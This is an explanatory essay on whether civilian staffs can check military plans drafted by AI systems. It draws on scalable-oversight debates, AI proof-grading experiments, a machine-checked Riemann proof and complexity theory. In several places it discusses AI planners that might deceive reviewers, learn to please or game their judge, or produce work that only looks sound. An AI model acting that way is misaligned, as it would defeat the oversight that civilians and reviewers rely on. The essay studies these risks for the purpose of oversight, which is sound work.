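# Whether AI military plans are easier to check than to make

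## What it means to check a military plan

A military plan is a written scheme for using armed forces to reach an objective. Officers write most plans, and in the United States and other democracies, elected leaders and their civilian appointees decide whether to accept the important ones. Most of those civilians, and many of their advisers, could not have written the plans themselves. Until recently, they could at least assume that an officer had thought through every line and could answer for it. AI systems now draft military plans faster than human staffs and, in some tests, with fewer errors. It therefore matters more than before whether civilians can check plans they could not have written.

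Here, the planner is whoever or whatever produces the plan, usually an AI system. The reviewer is the person, staff or system that must accept or reject a plan it did not write, usually a civilian staff without military planning experience.

### The parts of a plan

Most real plans are secret, so this section uses an invented one. An enemy has seized the capital of an allied island. A coalition plans to land troops and retake the city before enemy reinforcements arrive. Only one port within reach can unload heavy ships. The fighter aircraft that protect the landing fly from distant bases and can stay overhead only if tanker aircraft refuel them in flight.

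| Part of the plan | What it covers | The landing |
|---|---|---|
| Objective | What the operation is for | Retake the capital within 20 days |
| Forces | Who takes part | 15,000 troops, their ships, fighters and 30 tankers |
| Timing | What happens in which order | Day 1: 4,000 troops land on beaches. Day 3: they take the port. From day 5: the other 11,000 arrive through it |
| Supply | What the force consumes and how it arrives | 100 kg per soldier per day. The beaches can take 400 tonnes a day, the port 2,000 |
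| Assumptions | What the planner treats as true without knowing it | The port's cranes survive. 24 of the 30 tankers can fly on any day. A neighbouring country lends its airfield to the tankers |
| Branches | What to do if something goes wrong | If the enemy wrecks the port, engineers assemble a floating pier that takes 600 tonnes a day |

The parts of the plan depend on one another. At full strength the force uses 1,500 tonnes of supplies a day, which the port can handle easily. Without the port, the beaches can feed and fuel only 4,000 troops. Adding the floating pier raises the total to 1,000 tonnes a day, enough for 10,000. The branch for a wrecked port therefore has to assume a smaller force, and someone has to judge whether 10,000 troops can still take the city.

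### How a staff develops and compares plans

A military staff normally starts with several courses of action, each a proposed way of carrying out the task that sets out which forces do what, where and when, and then develops one of them into a detailed plan. Park, Shim and Kim (2026), in *Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System*, divide the work into four parts. Mission analysis establishes the objective, the constraints and the resources. The staff then develops courses of action, analyses them, and puts them to the commander for a decision. Meanwhile, intelligence officers study the ground and forecast what the enemy will probably do. Park and colleagues treat that forecast as very important, because a staff that misjudges the enemy's likely moves will base its own movements on that mistake.

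For the island, a staff might propose the landing through the port, an airborne assault on an inland airfield, and a blockade that starves the garrison out. US joint doctrine, in the manual known as Joint Publication 5-0, sets five tests for such proposals:

- **Adequate:** it can accomplish the mission within the commander's guidance. A landing that takes the port and stops there is inadequate, since the mission is the capital.
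- **Feasible:** the force can do it with the time, space and resources available. If the landing requires 24 tankers a day and only 18 can fly, it fails here.
- **Acceptable:** the advantage gained is worth the cost and the risk.
- **Distinguishable:** it differs enough from the other courses of action to offer a real choice. The same landing a day later does not count.
- **Complete:** it answers who, what, where, when, how and why.

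A staff applies these five screening tests early to reject proposals that do not deserve more work, but a course of action that passes all five may still lose the battle.

The remaining courses of action go into a wargame, a contest in which opponents make decisions and rules or umpires settle the results. Staff wargames run in cycles in which one side acts, the other reacts, and the first side responds. Afterwards the staff compares the courses of action, often by scoring them. Small Wars Journal's *AI-Enabled Wargaming at the U.S. Army Command and General Staff College* describes a November 2025 exercise in which the comparisons included scores such as 8 out of 10 for tempo and 7 out of 10 for sustainability. These scores are judgements rather than measurements, and deciding how much tempo should count against sustainability is also a judgement.

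### Four questions a reviewer may ask

Verifying a plan means establishing that it would, under stated conditions, do what the planner claims. But "check this plan" can mean at least four different things, and a civilian can make much more progress on some of them than on others.

Much of the work of checking whether the forces can carry out a plan is counting. Anyone with a spreadsheet can redo the supply sums for the landing and find that the pier and the beaches together support only 10,000 troops. A civilian usually lacks the military knowledge behind the inputs, such as whether 100 kg per soldier is realistic in heavy fighting, or whether a fleet of 30 tankers ever has 24 fit to fly. But these are questions of fact, which can be answered by asking a logistician or checking maintenance records. Professionals make mistakes here too. During the staff college exercise, an AI agent identified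 a fuel shortfall at a staging base that the officers responsible for supply had not yet noticed.

Military knowledge matters most in judging whether a plan will succeed against an enemy who reacts, but even experts cannot settle that question. Gallitelli (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Military Decision-Making Process*, draws three reasons for this from the Prussian theorist Carl von Clausewitz. Comparisons of numbers leave out courage, will and the quality of commanders; each side's actions change what the other does; and much of the information is wrong. Gallitelli, an Italian Army major, does not dismiss calculation, and cites Christopher Lawrence's work on 752 battles fought between 1904 and 1991, which supports the use of force ratios and casualty estimates. He also cites the view, from a 1988 congressional publication, that no model could predict a real conflict because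 nobody can quantify leadership, morale or tactical competence. The two positions are compatible, because a reviewer can use past battles to judge that the landing has decent odds and still be well short of verifying that it will succeed.

A civilian would also struggle to notice when the odds themselves are wrong. At the staff college, officers made the simulated enemy more lethal because the AI model had underestimated how many missiles a major power would fire at once. They could correct the model because they already had a figure in mind, whereas most civilian reviewers would have accepted its number.

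A reviewer needs alternatives to judge whether a better plan exists. A civilian with no military training can demand them and ask why the staff rejected the ones it did. Recognising that the staff never considered a promising option is harder and usually takes experience. An AI planner helps by making alternatives easy to produce, but they add little if they all share the same key feature, such as twenty landing plans that all depend on one port.

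Civilians are best placed to judge whether a plan serves its political purpose. They are more likely than a military planner to know whether the neighbouring government would survive lending its airfield to the coalition, or whether retaking a capital by bombardment would leave the allied government anything to govern. But that does not make them reliable. Gallitelli recounts how the Pentagon, under a civilian secretary, Robert McNamara, used the count of enemy dead to measure progress in Vietnam. Units inflated the figures, which did not measure the Viet Cong's determination to go on. A later study by General Douglas Kinnard found that only 2 percent of American commanders thought the body count was an effective measure.

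The questions also overlap. Access to the neighbour's airfield is a political matter, but without it the tankers cannot operate and the landing is infeasible, so a diplomat may be the only person checking the plan who can spot the problem.

### The civilian staff

In the United States, the Pentagon's policy office, under the Under Secretary for Policy, is mainly responsible for checking military plans. In 1986 Congress gave the office the job of guiding and reviewing contingency plans, which are plans for events that may never happen. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* describes this as part of an effort to strengthen civilian authority over the military. Under the Department of Defense's *DoDI 3000.15* (2020), reviewing and approving plans is the department's main way of overseeing how commands carry out its planning guidance. According to *Deputy Assistant Secretary of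 War for Plans and Posture*, published under the department's new name, the Department of War, a smaller office schedules and analyses the "in-progress reviews" at which the secretary and the under secretary examine plans still in development.

The people who check military plans are political appointees and career civil servants, along with some serving officers on assignment. Many know far more about a region, a treaty or a budget than about practical tasks such as unloading a ship. The senior ones usually receive a briefing that summarizes the plan, whose annexes and deployment schedules may run to hundreds or thousands of pages. They may have months, spread over several reviews, to check a contingency plan, but in a crisis they may have only days or hours.

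The usual name for how civilians and officers should deal with each other over such plans is the "unequal dialogue". Eliot Cohen, a scholar of strategy, coined the term in *Supreme Command* (2002), a study of Lincoln, Clemenceau, Churchill and Ben-Gurion as war leaders. As the Ashbrook Center's *It is Always Right to Probe* summarises it, both sides spoke bluntly, the leaders learned enough detail to ask uncomfortable questions, and nobody doubted that the civilian would make the final decision.

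The civilian leaders Cohen describes questioned human generals. A general who defended a bad assumption could be embarrassed by it, and the civilians could weigh the general's reputation. It is unclear how much of this applies when an AI system, rather than the officer giving the briefing, wrote the plan.

### AI planning tools in late 2026

Park and colleagues, who work in South Korean defence and university research, say that several countries are building systems to automate course-of-action planning, but that secrecy makes it hard to assess how mature these systems are. Their paper proposes a design and does not report on a working system. Gallitelli's representative example is COA-GPT, an experimental system that generates multiple courses of action for a staff to consider. The US Air Force has run experiments comparing AI planners directly with human staffs.

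In the staff college exercise, two groups totalling 32 officers used an AI agent loaded with the scenario, doctrine and tables of missile effectiveness. Between them they completed nine wargame turns in under three hours, while parallel teams working by hand completed two at most and often only one. Senior observers thought the resulting plans comparable to those of an experienced theatre headquarters. Small Wars Journal also reports that the groups with AI identified 40 percent more risks and branches. The college's own instructors and students wrote that account and do not explain how they counted, so the 40 percent figure deserves less trust than the number of turns. The officers repeatedly corrected the agent, including when its estimates of losses were too optimistic. They paused for 60 to 90 seconds to validate a turn.

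Everyday staff work has changed much less. In *Automating the Action Officer*, Canter (2026) draws on experience in the White House, the Pentagon and the intelligence community. He describes the Pentagon's action officers, who do its daily staff work, as still making charts, writing papers and giving briefings much as their predecessors did in 1956. He argues that tools exist to automate parts of this work, but that there are no shared concepts or guidance for using them widely.

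Planning also differs from target selection, a use of military AI that has attracted more public attention. Park and colleagues cite reports that the US military has integrated Claude, a language model made by Anthropic, into its Maven Smart System to analyse intelligence and prioritise potential targets. This produces a ranked list. A reviewer can check the evidence that a listed building is an ammunition depot and remove that entry without changing the others. In a plan, changing one part affects other parts. If the port opens two days late, the 11,000 troops wait at sea, the fighters must cover them for longer, and the tankers fly more sorties than scheduled.

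### False approval and false rejection

A reviewer can approve a flawed plan, which is a false approval, or reject a sound one, which is a false rejection. The result of the operation is not enough to tell whether the reviewer made either error, because a flawed plan can succeed by luck and a sound one can fail because of a storm.

Approving the landing plan when it is flawed could leave thousands of soldiers ashore without fuel. Rejecting it when it is sound is often no safer, because the coalition must then use another plan, perhaps a worse one, or wait while the enemy reinforces.

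As planners improve, a reviewer passes fewer flawed plans but rejects more sound ones. Suppose a reviewer catches 80 percent of flawed plans and wrongly rejects 20 percent of sound ones. A human staff submits 100 plans, of which 30 have serious flaws. The reviewer rejects 24 flawed plans and 14 sound ones, so most of the rejections are correct. Now an AI planner submits 100 plans, of which only 5 are flawed. At the same rates, the reviewer rejects 4 flawed plans and 19 sound ones, so more than four in five rejections are mistaken. A staff with that record will find it hard to keep objecting, and if it stops, the one flawed plan it already misses will be even harder to catch. Canter lists both distrust of valid machine outputs and too much deference to the machine under high stress among the risks of AI in staff work.

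The 20 percent is probably generous, too. Reviewers judge a plan partly by whether it resembles what competent officers would do. A plan better than any human's has to depart from human practice somewhere, and the departure will look like a mistake. Suppose the AI planner leaves the port alone until day 6 and sends a third of the tankers away on day 2. Any experienced officer would object. The planner may have calculated that the enemy will demolish the port's cranes as soon as troops approach, unless a feint elsewhere, which needs the tankers, first draws off the demolition teams. It could equally have failed to keep track of the tankers. The written plan would look the same in both cases. The reviewer can ask the planner for its reasons, but then has to judge those as well.

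## The argument that judging is easier than producing

A reviewer who has to judge a planner's reasons as well as its plan needs grounds for thinking that judging is easier than planning. AI safety researchers have argued about this for years, because they face the same problem with any AI system that outperforms the people supervising it. Scalable oversight is their term for methods meant to let weaker judges, human or machine, supervise more capable systems.

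Most of these methods assume that judging work takes less skill than producing it, which would let a judge supervise a system that is better than the judge at the work. A civilian who could never write a sound landing plan might still recognise one and reject unsound ones. Jason Wei, an AI researcher, gives everyday examples in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*. A sudoku takes much longer to solve than to check. A team of engineers needs years to write the code behind a site like Instagram, but checking that the site works is quick.

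The premise can also be applied repeatedly, as the alignment researcher Jan Leike explains in his talk *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. A person judging an AI system's work can use an AI assistant. Helping to judge the work is easier than producing it, so the assistant's help is easier to judge than the original system's work.

### Leike's examples

Leike made the argument most fully while he led alignment research at OpenAI. Alignment research aims to get AI systems to do what people intend. In *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022), he proposed that AI systems do most of this research while people check it, which saves effort only if checking the research takes much less work than doing it.

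He argues that judging is easier than producing in many fields. Most computer scientists believe that a large class of formal problems have solutions that are quick to check but slow to find. Spectator sports depend on the crowd being able to see who is ahead in a game that few of them could play well. Shoppers can compare smartphones without being able to build one. Employers assess their staff in a fraction of the time the staff spend working.

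The sports example is less relevant to reviewing plans than it seems, because a football crowd can tell who is winning from the scoreboard. Few in the crowd could say before kick-off whether the coach's plan would win. A civilian reviewing a war plan is always in that position, since the plan has to be judged before the outcome is known.

Leike's academic example is NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference. He estimates that a paper takes more than 1,000 hours to write, and its reviewers spend about 12 hours on it in total. Yet when separate committees reviewed the same papers, they agreed on whether to accept them 77 percent of the time. But two committees that each accepted a quarter of the papers at random would agree 62.5 percent of the time, because both would reject most of them. Agreement also doesn't show that the committees were right, since both can miss the same error. Leike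 claims only that reviewers can recognise a paper good enough to be accepted, and leaves open whether such papers advance knowledge.

He also lists exceptions. Signing your name is easier than telling whether a signature is yours. Buyers of nutritional supplements cannot tell what is in the bottle without expensive laboratory equipment, so poor products flood the market.

Two of Leike's caveats apply directly to military plans. Work designed to deceive the judge may be much harder to judge than honest work. It is also unclear how much easier judging is than producing without feedback from the real world. Leike asks whether code is still easier to judge than to write if the judge cannot run it. If the code might contain a hidden attack, he thinks writing a new version could be easier than finding the attack. Nobody can run a war plan before approving it, and a civilian staff cannot write its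 own version.

Leike also argues, for cases where the evidence is thin, that if alignment research were no easier to judge than to produce, a person who solved the problem could never convince anyone else. A similar argument applies to war plans, because if judging them took as much skill as writing them, civilian approval would have been a formality long before AI systems wrote any.

### Christiano, Wentworth and the refrigerator

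Paul Christiano, who helped develop the training of AI systems on human feedback, gives the premise a larger role. John Wentworth, an alignment researcher who disagrees with him, writes in *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024) that Christiano expects AI to go well mostly because people will delegate alignment work to AI systems. Christiano has also proposed a model in which a person splits a question among several assistants, who split their parts again, until each piece is small enough to answer at once. At every level someone has to rely on answers from below, so the scheme works only if judging those answers takes little effort.

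Christiano argues from everyday experience that reviewing a paper is easier than writing it, and that investigators often catch fraud with a tiny fraction of the effort that went into committing it. In his view, delegation requires only a meaningful risk that bad work will be detected. This standard works better for large batches of work, where one missed flaw does little harm, than for a landing, which a coalition carries out once.

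Wentworth objects that the mathematical support for the premise is nearly circular. The problems Leike cites belong to a class that computer scientists define by how easily a computer can check a solution, so checking is naturally the easier part. Outside that class, checking can be harder than producing. For example, it is easy to write a program that eventually stops, such as one line that prints a word, but Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can decide whether any given program will stop.

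Christiano replies that if he asks for a program that stops and can't tell whether the one he receives does, he can send it back and ask for one that obviously does. A civilian staff could likewise approve only plans simple enough to understand. This rule would prevent some false approvals but cause more false rejections. The staff would send back the plan that leaves the port alone until day 6, even if it were the best one available. Wentworth adds that the rule is weak against a producer that searches for work that seems obviously fine but isn't.

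Wentworth's other objection applies even when no one has bad intentions. He expects that if he researched almost any object in his house, such as his desk chair or refrigerator, he would find a defect that makes his life worse and that he would gladly have paid to avoid. A badly placed screen, for instance, gives its owner a sore neck hours later, and the owner may never connect the two. Because buyers don't notice such defects when choosing a product, manufacturers have little reason to fix them.

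Wentworth says that when choosing a new refrigerator, he could not write a formal test that only the best one for him would pass, because he does not know his own long-term values well enough. Even if an AI system gave him a proof that one refrigerator was best, he could not tell whether the proof rested on the right assumptions about those values.

One reply from readers of the essay was that Wentworth had attacked the wrong claim. The premise is that judging is easier than producing, and that can be true even if both are hard. A refrigerator's hidden flaws count against the premise only if building a better refrigerator would be easier than finding them. This is a fair reading, but it means the premise doesn't imply that a civilian can judge a military plan. If judging a landing plan takes five years of military experience and writing one takes fifteen, judging is much easier than producing,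 but a diplomat with no military experience can't do either.

The other reply was that complexity classes, the categories into which computer scientists sort problems by difficulty, have little to do with choosing a refrigerator. Counting all the ways to satisfy a set of logical conditions can be extremely slow, but the problem is precisely defined and trying every combination is sure to solve it. No method can find the best refrigerator until someone defines "best". If the shopper could write a formula for it, he could score every refrigerator in the shop. The mathematics therefore supports neither Leike nor Wentworth when nobody has defined success. Parts of a war plan have this problem. The coalition can define retaking the capital within 20 days, but it would struggle to define leaving the allied government with something to govern. McNamara's body count shows what can happen when officials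 make up a score because they have no definition of success.

Wentworth argues that a single property is enough to create AI risk if people's survival depends on it and they cannot verify it. He does not claim that every important property is hard to check. Similarly, the landing's fuel, shipping and legal basis may all pass inspection, but it will still fail if the enemy can destroy the port's cranes.

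### Judging the planner as well as the plan

In an essay on automating alignment research, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2025) distinguishes between judging an output and judging the process that produced it. For example, someone who wants to know whether a string theory textbook is accurate can study its contents or find out who wrote it and how. Most real evaluation combines the two, and judging the process matters more when the judge is less able to assess the output directly.

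Civilian reviewers can weigh a general's reputation, and they can usually assume that a human staff was trying to produce a good plan. Carlsmith points out that people have this kind of evidence about human colleagues but may lack it for AI systems. Even a system with no hidden aims may learn to please its judge or exploit a flaw in the test.

Carlsmith suggests two replacements for direct checking. Researchers can study how a system behaves on work they can check and use that to estimate how it will behave on work they cannot, and they can examine its internal workings. Both have limits for a war plan. If an AI planner's supply tables have been right a thousand times, that is good reason to trust its supply tables, but not much reason to trust its forecasts of the enemy. A system that deliberately misleads its testers could also make the evidence unreliable, so Carlsmith gives special weight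 to detecting such deception.

Carlsmith also sorts fields by how people judge work in them. In some fields, they check whether a number goes up or down. In ordinary science, they can rely on experiments and mathematics, and their record is fairly good. In philosophy, futurism and some political debate, they can only think and argue, and disagreements persist for a very long time. A war plan includes all these kinds of work. The tonnage crossing a beach is a number, and engineers can test whether the floating pier survives a heavy swell. Predicting whether the garrison will surrender once the port falls is closer to futurism, because nobody can test the prediction before the landing.

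Carlsmith doubts that a huge team of average online workers could judge new research in string theory, even if the task were broken into small pieces and AI systems debated the relevant points in front of them. A civilian policy staff, with its regional experts and lawyers, is much better equipped. But his example suggests that judges need some minimum knowledge before any method can help them.

### An experiment with hard mathematics

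In *Hard2Verify*, Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) measured how well AI models judge work at the edge of their own ability. They collected 80 recent problems from ten mathematics competitions, including the International Mathematical Olympiad, and had three leading models write step-by-step proofs. Human experts spent more than 500 hours marking all 1,860 steps in 200 of the proofs. A step failed if it contained a mistake, lacked a proper justification or relied on an earlier mistake. By that standard, 1,080 steps (58 percent) were correct. The researchers then had 29 models grade the same steps and compared their marks with the experts'.

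Pandit and colleagues compared judging with producing by having the three models that wrote the proofs grade their own work. On most problems, each model graded a larger share of the steps correctly than it had written correctly. They conclude that a verifier may not need to be as capable as the system it checks.

However, the comparison favours the grader. A grader chooses between "correct" and "incorrect", so it would get about half the steps right by guessing at random. That would beat the model's score on any problem where the model wrote fewer than half the steps correctly. A better measure averages the grader's accuracy on correct steps with its accuracy on incorrect ones, so that guessing scores about 50%.

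| Model grading the steps | Score (guessing = 50) |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 86.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 70.6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 54.3 |

The best graders were therefore well above chance, while the weak ones consistently failed by passing almost every step. The graders' ranking also roughly followed their ability to solve hard problems, and Pandit and colleagues suggest that a judge may need a certain level of solving ability before it can verify at all. If this applies to people, it is bad for civilians, because a reviewer below that level would rarely reject a sound plan but would approve a great many flawed ones.

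The grader's skill relative to the producer's also mattered. Claude Sonnet 4 was the weakest of the three models at writing proofs, with only 4 of its 72 entirely correct. Its errors were the easiest for all three models to catch, and it could not reliably find errors in the other two models' proofs. If a producer keeps improving and its judge does not, the remaining errors should therefore become harder for the judge to catch.

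Some of the missed errors resemble mistakes that could occur in a plan. In one proof, Gemini 2.5 Pro made a general claim but proved it only for a single value. A fairly strong grading model accepted the step, but a human expert caught the error. A planner would make the same mistake if it showed that a landing schedule works in calm weather and then assumed that it works in any weather.

The graders did considerably better when they reasoned for longer. One small model, for example, rose from about 60 to 71 on a related score. A majority vote among as many as 16 quick judgements by the same model hardly helped. A staff might likewise gain more from one reader with enough time than from several hurried ones, although people differ from one another more than repeated runs of a model do.

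### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

The best evidence for the argument is a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, found with Claude and released on 20 November 2026. The hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed, was perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics. The proof consisted of 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. It had no accompanying paper because written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages (Torres 2026, *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*), which would take almost 14 years to read at 50 pages a day.

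Maier (2026), in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, notes that people claim to have proved the hypothesis every year and that almost all of them are wrong, so mathematicians had good reason to be suspicious of this proof. Yet the maintainers of Lean and its shared mathematics library, Mathlib, certified it the next day.

According to the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), experts had already vetted the formal statement of the hypothesis, and dozens of people compiled the code without errors. Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem it proved was exactly the vetted statement. Several proof checkers, written by different people in different programming languages, then confirmed that the proof was valid. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) describes a separate check of all 175,187 files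 on university computers, which found that the result depended only on Lean's three standard axioms.

The reviewers were able to verify a proof that they could not have produced and could not yet explain, because checking it did not require understanding it. Rubinstein also wrote a 265-page guide to the proof with the help of AI models, but the argument still rested on thirteen statements that the guide did not prove.

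Several features of their task made this possible. The first was a short statement that everyone accepted. Loeffler and Stoll (2025) describe in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* how they wrote the hypothesis into Mathlib before anyone had a proof, so Alpöge and Claude did not decide what would count as success. The aim of retaking the capital within 20 days is just as short, but the coalition would not accept every plan that might achieve it, such as flattening the city. The coalition could add conditions about casualties, the city and the neighbouring country, but its members would argue over each one. A complete set of conditions might be as hard to write as the plan.

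Lean also has fixed rules. Every step must follow from the axioms and earlier steps, and the axioms never change. A plan's arithmetic follows fixed rules too, but its inputs do not. A program can confirm that the fighters stay fuelled if 24 tankers fly each day, but not that 24 will fly.

Finally, a valid mathematical proof stays valid, but an enemy can ruin a military plan after it has been checked. A landing plan that passes review on Monday can be useless by Thursday if the enemy has moved missiles within range of the port.

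The Lean and Mathlib communities prepared for the possibility that the proof's producer was hostile. They ran the proof checkers on an inert copy of the proof, so that malicious code in the original could not interfere. Two of the checkers had also been formally proved unable to accept a false proof. A civilian staff has no comparable protection against a planner that is trying to mislead it.

### When the argument holds

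*Ascertaining Learning* (Osano, October 2026), a paper on university mathematics, argues that overseeing an AI system takes little skill only where there is an easy way to check the answer. A student who can't solve an equation can still substitute the proposed answer and see whether the two sides match. But deciding whether the equation fits the situation takes about as much skill as setting it up, and often more, because people find it easier to avoid a convincing mistake than to spot one in someone else's work. Osano ran no new experiment but cites earlier research in which undergraduates judged proofs by their format and symbols instead of their logic. The weak graders in *Hard2Verify* similarly accepted work too readily.

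Applied to the landing, the test gives mixed results:

| Claim in the plan | Cheap check | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| The port can supply the whole force | Multiply 15,000 troops by 100 kg and compare the total with 2,000 tonnes a day | Whether 100 kg is enough in heavy fighting |
| 24 of the 30 tankers can fly on any day | Read the maintenance records | Whether the fleet can keep that up under attack |
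| The neighbouring country will lend its airfield | Ask for the signed agreement | Whether its government will honour it once the fighting starts |
| The enemy will leave the cranes intact | None | The whole claim |
| Retaking the capital will restore the allied government | None | The whole claim |

Judging part of a plan is easier than producing it when someone can define success in advance and check for it without the planner's skill. The result of the check must not depend on how an enemy reacts, and the reviewer must know enough to recognise an error or have a tool that can detect it.

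These conditions are partly within a reviewer's control. Osano says there is no easy way to check the validity of a proof step, which is right for a proof in ordinary prose, but a computer can check the same step once someone has written the proof in Lean. A civilian staff can likewise refuse a plan written as prose and slides, and require one that lists its assumptions and gives its quantities and schedules in a form that a program can check. That would make the tankers and the tonnage much easier to review, but reviewers would still have to rely on a forecast of the enemy's decision about the cranes.

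## What computer science proves about checking plans

Computer scientists can prove theorems about how hard it is to check a plan if it is written in a form that a program can check. They measure how fast the work grows as the problem gets bigger, whether a person or a machine does it. By that measure, checking a plan is far easier than finding one when the planner knows every fact and nobody interferes. Chance and an enemy make checking much harder, and in some cases as hard as finding a plan.

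### A world without surprises

*On the Computational Complexity of Plan Verification, (Bounded) Plan-Optimality Verification* (Lin, Olz and colleagues, 2024) uses the standard definition of a planning problem. A problem consists of facts, which are either true or false, and actions, which change them. Each action has preconditions, the facts that must be true before anyone can take it, and effects, the facts it makes true or false. The problem also specifies which facts are true at the start and which must be true at the end (the goal). A plan is a sequence of actions that leads from the start to the goal.

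The island landing might look like this in a very simple version:

| Action | Facts it needs | Facts it makes true | Facts it makes false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land on the beaches | Ships offshore | Advance force ashore | None |
| Bombard the port | Ships offshore | Garrison gone from port | Cranes working |
| Outflank the port | Advance force ashore | Garrison gone from port | None |
| Take the port | Advance force ashore, garrison gone from port | Port held | None |
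| Unload the main force | Port held, cranes working | Main force ashore | None |
| Take the capital | Main force ashore | Capital held | None |

Suppose a planner's goal is to hold the capital, and at the start the ships are offshore and the port's cranes are working. The planner proposes to land, bombard the port, take it, unload the main force and take the capital. Each step sounds reasonable. To check the plan, a program keeps a list of the facts that are currently true and, before each action, checks that the list contains the facts the action needs. Someone who knows nothing about ports could do this by hand. The program stops at the fourth action because unloading requires working cranes, and the bombardment removed "cranes working" from the list. If the planner outflanks the port instead of bombarding it, the plan passes.

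Doubling the length of a plan roughly doubles the work of checking it. A problem is in the class P, for polynomial time, if the number of steps needed to solve it grows no faster than some fixed power of its size, such as the square or the cube. Lin and colleagues place plan checking in P.

Finding a plan is much harder than checking one. With 50 possible actions and 30 steps, there are about 10⁵¹ sequences, and checking any one of them takes 30 steps. Good planning programs skip most of the sequences, but no known method is fast in every case. Tom Bylander proved in 1994 that deciding whether any plan exists is PSPACE-complete. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. "Complete" means that the problem is in PSPACE and is as hard as any other problem there, so a fast method for deciding whether a plan exists would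 give a fast method for every problem in PSPACE.

Part of the difficulty is that even the shortest plan can be very long. *Learning How to Search for Plans with Exponentially Less Space* (2026) gives the example of the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks to another peg, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for d disks takes 2^d − 1 moves, which is more than a billion for 30 disks. Checking a plan is quick relative to the plan's length, so it can still take a long time if the plan is very long.

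Even long military plans have fewer than a billion steps. If the planner sets a modest limit on length, deciding whether a plan exists becomes NP-complete. NP is the class of problems for which every "yes" answer has a short proof that a computer can check in polynomial time, and in this case the proof is the plan itself.

Quantities that vary continuously, such as time and fuel, can further widen the gap between the difficulty of making a plan and that of checking it. According to *Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems* (2026), no method can decide in every such case whether a plan exists. But if the planner supplies a timetable with definite departure times and steady fuel consumption, checking it still requires only arithmetic.

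Leike cited the belief that problems like finding a short plan are harder to solve than to check, but nobody has yet proved it. If P equalled NP, a computer could both find and check such a plan in polynomial time. In November 2026 Anthropic published a computer-checked proof for an algebraic version of the P versus NP question, which Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) calls the year's most important result in the field so far. The original question remains open, and experts disagree about how soon it will be settled. *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets* (Basu and Sabin, 2026) quotes the theorist Scott Aaronson, who feels that a proof is not far off, while Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026) advises readers not to expect one from AI soon.

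### Whether a better plan exists

A reviewer may also want to know whether a plan is the best available. If "best" means shortest, Lin and colleagues show that checking this is coNP-complete. In coNP, every "no" answer has a short proof. For example, a 29-step plan that passes the check proves that a 30-step plan isn't the shortest. If the 30-step plan is the shortest, there is no known way to prove it briefly in every case. Reading the plan doesn't help, because the reviewer has to establish that no plan of 29 steps or fewer would work.

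Lin and colleagues show that checking whether a plan comes within a set margin of the best is as hard as checking whether it is the best. A civilian staff should therefore give little weight to a planner's claim that no better plan exists, unless the planner can explain how it ruled out the others. But if an officer or another AI system proposes a rival plan, the staff can check it quickly.

Armies also care about how a plan is put together. Doctrine might divide the seizure of a port into approved smaller tasks, and a commander might insist that the plan follow it. *On the Complexity of HTN Plan Verification* (Behnke, Höller and Biundo, 2015) proves that checking whether a plan follows from such a hierarchy is NP-complete. This is true even when the reviewer already has a sequence of actions that works, because the reviewer must also find how the approved methods could have produced it.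 Checking is quick if every method fixes the order of its smaller tasks, or if the planner hands over a complete derivation, showing which method produced each action and which larger task the action belongs to. A reviewer who has to enforce doctrine should ask for that derivation along with the plan.

### Adding chance

Suppose the landing depends on an air strike. Aircraft first try to suppress the enemy's air defences, which works half the time. If it works, the strike succeeds with probability 1/2. If it doesn't, the strike succeeds with probability 1/4. The plan can succeed in two ways:

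- Suppression works and the strike succeeds: 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4
- Suppression fails and the strike succeeds anyway: 1/2 × 1/4 = 1/8

The total is 3/8, or 37.5 percent. *The Computational Complexity of Probabilistic Planning* (Littman, Goldsmith and Mundhenk, 1998) calls this figure the value of the plan. The paper uses the same odds in an example about a sand castle, which is more likely to survive the waves if its builder digs a moat first.

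The paper also gives results for longer plans. If the aircraft always make two attempts at suppression before the strike, the probability of success rises to 43.75 percent. If the plan has a branch, so that they make up to three attempts but stop as soon as one works, the probability rises to 46.875 percent and they fly fewer suppression missions, 1.75 on average instead of two.

These sums are easy because there are few paths. Two steps with two outcomes each give four paths, ten steps give 1,024, and thirty give more than a billion. With sixty steps, a computer adding up a billion paths a second would need more than 36 years.

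Evaluating a plan can take less work when different paths lead to the same situation. If only the number of the coalition's 30 tankers that can fly matters, there are just 31 cases to consider. If it also matters which ones can fly, because each has its own base and its own place in the refuelling schedule, there are more than a billion. Littman and colleagues prove that evaluating a plan takes polynomial time when the possible situations are few enough to list one by one. When a short description covers an exponential number of situations, as with the 30 different tankers, evaluating a plan is PP-complete.

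PP is a class of questions about majorities. A typical one is whether a logical formula is true for more than half of the possible ways to assign "true" and "false" to its variables. Whether a plan succeeds more than half the time is the same kind of question. A reviewer can't answer it by finding one successful path, because they have to weigh all the paths.

Because every problem in NP is also in PP, checking a fixed plan in a world with chance is at least as hard as finding a short plan in a world without it. Finding a good plan under chance appears to be harder still. Littman and colleagues show that it is NP^PP-complete, so a computer could do it by guessing a plan and then evaluating the guess with a second program that can solve any problem in PP.

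Adding loops to a plan changes these complexity classes, though adding branches does not. An order to keep striking until the radar goes silent is a loop, because nobody knows in advance how many strikes it will take. Littman and colleagues prove that evaluating a plan with loops is PSPACE-complete, whether or not its actions have random outcomes. Finding such a plan is also PSPACE-complete, so checking is no longer in an easier class than finding. A reviewer can avoid this by requiring a limit on the number of repetitions, since an order to strike up to three times is only a series of branches.

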